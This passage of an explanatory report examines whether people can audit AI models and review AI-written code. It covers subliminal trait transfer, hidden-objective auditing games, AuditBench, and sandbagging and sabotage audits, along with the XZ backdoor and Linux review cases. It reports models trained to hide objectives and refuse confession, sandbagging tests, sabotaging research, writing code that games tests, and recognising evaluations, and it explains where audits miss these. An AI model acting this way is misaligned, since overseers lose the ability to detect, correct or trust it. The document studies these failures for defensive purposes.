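Someone who read all 10,000 answers would find only numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would correctly pick the panda-loving teacher's about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a reviewer would need examples of both kinds to train it.

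One hypothesis is that a model's words and numbers are entangled, so that making "panda" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers slightly more likely. A teacher model that favors pandas would write those numbers a little more often, and a student model that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "panda". A different model would have different accidental links. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that the effect did not appear when teacher and student started from different base models.

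The strength of the effect varies greatly. In the replication, preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals, and students came to favour a few animals less after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred them. The effect was large in a Qwen model, smaller in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new kinds of training task, but its strength again varied. In the summary-writing task, a preference for whales passed on almost every time and a preference for giraffes not at all.

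Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) asked a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase texts without changing their meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference could rise even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal, where a reviewer who understood every sentence might expect it to fall.

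Shorter answers did not help either. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that one-digit numbers carried more of the trait than three-digit numbers, although they had expected the opposite. Ten thousand answers of ten digits each can hold about 330,000 bits, far more than the few bits that Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow an oracle.

### How worrying is this for a successor?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that takes less computation than adjusting all the weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them, whose size is set by its rank. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a LoRA correction of rank 8 contains only 64,000. They found that traits transferred best at an intermediate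 rank, which differed between animals, and did not transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights.

The replication used LoRA at rank 8 throughout, so it does not resolve this objection. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not disclose the service's fine-tuning method. The evidence that traits would pass on this way is much weaker if a company adjusts all of the successor model's weights.

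The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. In one test, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 13%, close to the original model's 9%. As Nief and colleagues say, this makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait. It also makes the trait easier to miss, because a tester who left out the system prompt would have seen little difference from the original model.

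An engineer who receives AI-written training data therefore has better options than reading more of it. She could have an unrelated model write the data, although this may not suit a company that wants its best model to improve itself. She could also train one copy of the successor on the data and another on similar data from a model she trusts, then compare their behaviour. In the Qwen experiment, the difference was clear. Student models trained on numbers from an animal-loving model gave a proper one-animal answer only about half the time, compared with 99% for the other students. But the researchers already knew to ask about animals, and an engineer might not know what to ask about.

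### Looking for a goal that nobody has described

Auditors have to find a model's trait without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could do this. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed mistakes in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, and film recommendations. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes and to conceal this. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models.

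Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only question the model. The successful teams combined unusual prompts, data searches and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into recurring patterns. A single oddity, such as chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong, might be easy to notice, but the teams had to work out that one objective explained dozens of such oddities.

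Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave a different model the same objective, and questioning it revealed almost nothing. One method is to ask the model to complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. This had revealed something about reward models in 11.4% of attempts on the original model, but it almost never worked on the new one. A sparse autoencoder did reveal a pattern that was active when the model recommended films, added decimal places or urged users to vote. The researchers already knew the objective, so they could not tell whether a team that didn't know it could have worked it out from this pattern.

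The original game was also easier for anyone who could search the training data, because the documents described the supposed mistakes in plain English. The same search would find nothing in the panda-loving model's numbers.

### What automated auditors find

Anthropic builds AI auditors because models can now behave in far more ways than its researchers could test by hand. Researchers can also run an AI auditor on the same model many times, whereas a human team can't repeat the audit once it has learned the answer.

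| Task | Auditor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game | Human teams | 3 of 4 |
| The same game | One AI agent with several kinds of tool | 13% |
| The same game | Many AI agents with pooled findings | 42% |
| The same game, without the training data | AI agent with a tool that describes internal activity in words | 12–15% |
| The same game | AI agent with other interpretability tools | under 3% |
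| AuditBench, 56 models with planted behaviours | AI agent that can only chat | 35.5% |
| AuditBench | AI agent with the most successful tool | 58% |

The second and third rows come from Anthropic's 2025 report *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Pooling helped because a single agent tended to fixate on its first idea. But the gain is smaller than it looks. If each agent had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one in a group of four would succeed 43% of the time, so either the agents tend to fail together or pooling fails to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones.

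The tool in the fourth row comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One copy of a model learns to describe another copy's internal activity in words, and a third learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Some descriptions still contain false statements, such as quotes that were never in the conversation. A researcher can catch those by checking the conversation, but false statements about the model's motives are much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

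*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on 14 behaviours, each planted in four models. Some were obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appeared only in certain situations, such as leaving loopholes when writing reward functions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An audit counted as successful if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right, so even a successful audit could leave the engineer with nine wrong guesses to investigate.

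The most successful tools used a second AI to write many varied prompts. Tools that looked inside the model helped less, partly because the auditor did not always understand what they showed. For example, one planted behaviour was writing programs that pass tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder pointed to programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, some reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study looked at the right line of code and misjudged it.

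Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. The hardest models had learned from example conversations, and their training had explicitly penalised confessions.

Some misses may be due to flaws in the benchmark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour, even on prompts meant to trigger it. The paper's audit method then worked on all seven, which is a better result than any in the table, but these models were chosen because their behaviour was clear.

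### False alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute with other researchers. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, so a successor that sandbagged might pass a test for dangerous abilities despite having them.

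The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three had harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. In a second round, they could also train the models, and they judged two of the five correctly, while random guessing would typically get two or three right.

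In the second round, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question did restore its full performance. Some harmless models also improved, so it was hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. But a developer who wants to measure a successor's capabilities can give every model this training without deciding which ones are sandbagging.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Researchers trained three of five versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it. A researcher working with an automated auditor judged all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone would have caught only one saboteur. It produced about 2,100 test conversations, and its notes on individual conversations usually flagged the sabotage, but its overall summary and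 average scores obscured this evidence. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations.

These saboteurs did not try to hide, whereas the team that made the sandbagging models was trying to fool the auditors. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to find, because no single conversation would be enough to prove it.

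### What reading the code and auditing the model can each find

A careful reader of design C's line about silence can find the flaw before the company trains or runs anything. An auditor might test the finished successor for weeks and miss the flaw if somebody always answered the successor's requests. An audit is more useful for the penalty on questions, because the auditor can give the trained model unclear requests and see what it does.

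An audit can easily miss rare behaviour. If a successor misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, and test conversations resemble real ones, a test of 2,100 conversations has an 88% chance of including an example. If it misbehaves in one in 100,000, the chance is about 2%. An auditor can improve these odds by guessing what triggers the behaviour, though that would not help against the cryptographers' undetectable backdoors.

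A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas source code stays the same when somebody reads it. Anthropic's tool for describing a model's internal activity found signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of the conversations in one safety evaluation, although Claude never said so, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to make tests look more like real use. When they gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code, its realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the tested models cheated did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests may not have understated cheating by much.

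A programmer who finds a flaw in code can usually change the line responsible, but an audit of a trained model may reveal only a symptom. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's researchers had to trace this to particular training data.

### Whether planted flaws are a fair test

Researchers planted nearly all the flaws in these experiments, and flaws that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the flaws in their own models may be too easy to find, because fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal activity, while a flaw that develops over a whole training run might be more spread out. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows that a planted flaw can separate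 cleanly from the rest of a model. The researchers used small LoRA corrections to plant three objectives, one of which was to promote an invented dessert brand. They found internal patterns linked to each objective, and suppressing those patterns removed the behaviour completely. They also knew which prompts would bring it out.

Taylor and colleagues point out that planted flaws can also be too hard to find. Their sandbagging models had learned directly when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to underperform might write down its reasons, which an auditor could read, but it might also adapt to whatever the auditor tried. Models with natural flaws would also rarely have been trained not to confess them, unless developers accidentally rewarded concealment.

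AuditBench deals with this problem by planting each behaviour in several ways. The large differences in success rates suggest the method matters a great deal. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which method produces flaws most like those of future models. They recommend testing audit tools on many kinds of model.

Audits have also found flaws that nobody planted. Besides the cause of the language switching, Anthropic's automated auditors found that Claude 4 models tended to drift into talk of spiritual bliss. But these behaviours were visible in what the models wrote, and nothing suggests the models were trying to hide them. As with code review in real projects, nobody knows how many flaws the audits missed.

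## Review in practice in open-source software and at AI companies

In ordinary work, people learn that a review missed a flaw only if something later exposes it. Two cases from open-source software, whose code anyone may read, are unusually well documented because the people involved discussed them in public.

### A backdoor from a trusted maintainer

Many versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a package for compressing files. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time on a computer running a development version of Debian Linux. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that he first suspected Debian's packaging, but then traced the problem to XZ itself. Somebody had put a backdoor into the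 project's code and its published releases.

One of XZ's maintainers, the people who decide which changes the project accepts, planted the backdoor. This person had spent years preparing the compromise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library*, and TechTarget puts it at two years. XZ was a small project, so a maintainer could publish a release without anyone else approving it. The packagers who added the release to Debian's development version did not notice the backdoor.

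Part of the backdoor was only in the release files, the bundles that Linux distributors download, so someone could have read every line in the project's public repository without seeing that part. As with Thompson's compiler, the program people ran did not match the source they could read. *xz Backdoor CVE-2024-3094* (Arasaratnam, Pursell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the backdoor went only into packages for certain Linux distributions and one type of processor. Anyone who built and tested XZ in another way would have had a copy without the backdoor.

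Freund found the backdoor through its side effects and read the code only afterwards. If the backdoor had used less processor time, he might have had no reason to look. The project's original maintainer later removed the backdoor and published a clean version.

The engineer can guard against part of this by building the successor only from the exact files her colleagues have reviewed. Deciding how much to trust an author's record is harder. Carlsmith suggests that reviewers consider how an AI's earlier proposals turned out, and the XZ maintainer looked good by that standard. The maintainer's earlier contributions were real, and they put the maintainer in a position to publish the backdoor.

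### Test patches sent to the Linux kernel

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately flawed changes, or patches, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They wanted to know whether reviewers would accept them.

The accounts differ slightly on how many patches the researchers sent. Cook (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, quotes a timeline with five messages. The university's statement, in the same discussion, lists four patches, one of them valid. That patch seems to have been valid by accident. Biggers (2021), in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, identified an accepted patch that matched an example in the researchers' paper. It contained no bug, apparently because its author had misunderstood what one of the kernel's functions does.

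None of the three remaining flawed patches got into the kernel. Sharma's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* quotes the conclusion of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board that invalid patches "were caught, or ignored". A developer who ignores a patch hasn't found its flaw, but the kernel is still safe because a patch that nobody answers stays out. In Design C, by contrast, silence counts as permission.

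The university's patches caused a much bigger dispute in April 2021, when the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman received another batch of poor ones. He assumed that the experiment had resumed, banned the university from contributing and asked for a review of everything it had ever submitted. He had good reason to be suspicious, but the new patches were honest work. One reader of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) thought they were so bad that nobody could have told them apart from sabotage.

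The second review covered 435 changes that the kernel had already accepted. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results:

| Result of the second review | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by a later change | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
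| Withdrawn at the author's request | 1 |

The same review process that stopped three planted flaws had therefore let through at least 64 faulty changes from people who were trying to help. Of these, 39 were still unfixed when the scandal prompted developers to look again. The board thanked 85 developers for their help in finding them, by another LWN reader's count.

The board recommended that the university have an experienced developer check its patches before sending them, and promised written advice for researchers. In its *Researcher Guidelines*, the Linux kernel community now asks researchers to explain how they found a problem, how it could arise on a running system, why they believe the fix is correct, how they tested it and who else has reviewed it. It also recommends that first-time contributors have someone vet their patches privately.

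An engineer could ask a tool AI for the same information, because an author who has to describe a test may realise that there wasn't one. However, a saboteur could still give a plausible answer to every question.

### Why these cases cannot give a miss rate

Three patches are far too few to conclude that Linux reviewers miss no planted flaws and XZ's reviewers miss all of them. If kernel reviewers missed half of all planted flaws, they would stop all three one time in eight. Even with a miss rate of 63%, they would do so about one time in 20.

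The XZ backdoor is one case, and people know about it only because Freund noticed the slow logins. Any list of such cases leaves out the backdoors that nobody has found. An LWN reader made this point about the kernel, arguing that bad patches could equally have come from someone who never published a paper about them, and would then most likely have gone unnoticed.

The 64 faulty changes don't give a miss rate either, because nobody counted the faulty patches from the university that reviewers rejected. Reviewers missed half of the faulty patches if they rejected 64, but about 9% if they rejected 640. Some of the 349 changes that passed the second review may also be faulty.

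To measure how often reviewers miss flaws in real work, someone would have to plant many flaws and record what happens to each. The kernel's guidelines now forbid this unless the developers involved agree. The rule is reasonable, since the patches wasted volunteers' time and could have harmed users. But it makes measurement harder, because reviewers who expect a test will look more carefully, as reviewers did when Braz and colleagues told them to look for security problems.

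A company can test its reviewers more easily. An LWN reader compared the kernel patches to the fake phishing emails his employer sends to see who clicks. Another replied that somebody senior approves those tests and that employees accept monitoring when they take the job. An AI company could likewise ask its reviewers to agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests, then plant flaws in a few of the designs they receive. It would need a reliable way to withdraw those designs before anyone built them.

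### AlphaEvolve and improvements that a computer can score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is probably the closest real example of what the engineer is asking for. It uses language models to write better programs, and some of those programs help train the company's next models.

A person describes the problem, supplies a simple program that solves it badly, and writes an evaluator, a program that scores solutions. A language model then alters some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool. The system also keeps some variety, for example in program length, so that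 the search doesn't narrow to versions of one idea.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses that include scheduling work in data centres, designing hardware circuits and improving kernels for matrix multiplication. A kernel here is a short program that carries out one operation on a chip, and is unrelated to the Linux kernel.

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in the training of Gemini, the company's main language model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. The company also reports that a new scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and that a simplified circuit went into the design of a coming AI chip after engineers had checked it. Gemini models helped write these improvements, so a Gemini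 model contributed to building its successors, although the contribution was small and people decided what to use.

This arrangement suits human review because the output is ordinary code. Google DeepMind saw it as an advantage that engineers could read and debug the scheduling rule, unlike a neural network. Reviewers can check whether a faster kernel gives the right product, as they can with Strassen's formulas, and anyone can time it.

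The evaluator is the difficult part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery. They spent many months finding the constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions, and many of those constraints became clear only once they saw early results. Adding a constraint and running the loop again, as Karnofsky advises, can therefore take longer than it sounds, even in mathematics, where people can usually say exactly what counts as a solution. Nobody has an evaluator that the engineer could use to check whether a penalty for asking questions will make a model careless with databases.

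Anthropic runs a similar test on each of its new models. It gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks for a faster version that still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company cautions that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and that people shouldn't expect real training runs to speed up as much. The fixed checks may also miss many errors, as benchmarks did with the evolved programs that scored well and then crashed on unusual inputs.

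In another of Anthropic's tests, the model only gives advice. The company looked through records of its researchers' work with Claude and found 129 moments when someone had chosen the wrong direction. It showed various models the record up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was Anthropic's best model five months earlier.

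But these were all moments when the person had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who met both kinds of moment equally often and always followed the model's advice would improve her choices about 42% of the time. To do better, she would have to know when to ignore the advice, but she can't yet see how the session will end. The figures also depend on Claude being a fair judge of suggestions from models closely related to it.

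### Eight times as much code

A reviewer who can judge each proposal may still not have time to review them all. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged (added to the shared code) eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

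The number of lines matters a great deal to a reviewer, though. Suppose an engineer used to produce 500 lines a day and a colleague read them at 400 lines an hour, which is already faster than Smart Bear recommends. The review took an hour and a quarter. At the same speed, eight times as much code takes ten hours, more than a working day. If the colleague still has only an hour and a quarter, she can read one line in eight or read everything at 3,200 lines an hour, nearly a line a second.

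Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it can enter the code. The company examined past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition, but about two thirds would still have got through. The estimate covers only bugs that caused an incident somebody noticed, and it comes from the company that makes the reviewer.

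As evidence that Claude's code works, Anthropic says that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. This could mean that the code is getting better, or that people with eight times as much code to look at are examining each part less closely. Anthropic's other measure, the share of coding sessions that succeed, rose to 76% on the most open-ended tasks, but another copy of Claude decides which sessions count as successes.

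One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is one person's remark, and the same person describes other days when everything works well. But someone who has lost track of what their agents did is poorly placed to review what those agents propose next, and a count of merged lines would not reveal this problem.

### What happened to review at one company

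*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed outside study of this pressure. It covers 196,212 changes made by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a business software company that uses AI heavily but does not develop frontier models. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of changes that each engineer merged. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

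It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

He and colleagues give the amount of review as percentages. Converting these into numbers of changes shows more clearly what happened:

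| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Given a written comment by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than at the start of the period, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Many of the human reviews were approvals without comment, and the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these as before while writing no more comments. The records don't show whether those reviewers read the changes carefully, or at all. Near the end of the period, the company started to let some changes through with only an AI review.

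Reviewers scrutinized the AI-written changes they looked at. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. The number of review rounds did not differ. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for code by people. AI-written code seems to need at least as much of a reviewer's attention as code by people, and there is far more of it.

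The company's revert rate, the share of changes made to undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Authors also did not open more bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. If the reduced review had let in a lot of broken code, these measures should have risen. He and colleagues take them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

The revert rate cannot show that reviewers were catching the serious flaws, because developers revert a change after somebody notices that it has done harm. That can take a long time, as with the 39 faulty changes in the Linux kernel, which stayed in place until developers had another reason to examine them. A successor's rule about silence might never be reverted, because it causes no visible failure. He and colleagues add that the measures miss incidents and code that is becoming hard to maintain. The company's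 label for AI-written changes may also favour safer ones.

The evidence also comes from only one company, which set no limit on its developers' spending on AI tools and had many recent projects, where the gains were largest. At a company developing frontier models, reviewers could face more pressure because the models write more of the code, or less because the company has more reason to protect their time.

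### What AI developers promise and what outsiders can see

AI companies have written rules for models that speed up AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which model abilities require extra precautions, treats self-improvement as one of its main categories. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can do AI research entirely by itself. One sign of this would be several months of progress at the company at five times the 2024 rate. OpenAI requires stronger security at the High level and promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

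These thresholds measure how capable a model is and how fast research goes, not how much of the resulting work people have read or understood. A company could stay below them even if its reviewers approved most changes without comment.

Anthropic thinks that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand, and that people may not manage to build the tools to detect this. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argues that a company that paused alone would mostly change who was in the lead. The pause it describes therefore depends on its competitors and on verification methods that do not exist yet. Its report gives the share of code that Claude writes but not the share that a person reads before it is merged.

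Outsiders can estimate the second figure only where the code is public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations, 179 of which are prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI authorship. The real share could be higher, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

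A person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, the same share as in early 2024. For AI-written changes, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. The rate was lowest, at under 30%, for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", who showed the strongest signs of automation. Automation may not fully explain that low rate, because the group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

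Two other accounts of open-source projects give similar evidence. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research in which many AI-written changes received no review. AI agents did a substantial part of the review that took place, and the people involved were often steering the agent instead of examining its code independently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made with AI's help were closed without an explicit review. Many of these changes came from contributors who owned little or none of a project's code, and projects approved their work faster and with less scrutiny than the work of core members. The pattern was the opposite for changes that people wrote alone.

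So newcomers were getting less scrutiny than established members, although people are usually given less scrutiny because they have a good record. The XZ case shows that even a good record can mislead, but a reviewer who approves a stranger's AI-written change without reading it doesn't even have a record to rely on. Some of these changes may have been too small to need much review.

A formal review also proves less than it seems to. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all changes had only a person's silent approval, and each of those would count as reviewed in an open-source project. The title of *Comprehension Audits* refers to a stricter standard, whether people understand the work. Outsiders can't even count the reviewed changes for most of the code behind a frontier model, because it is in private repositories that only the company can search.
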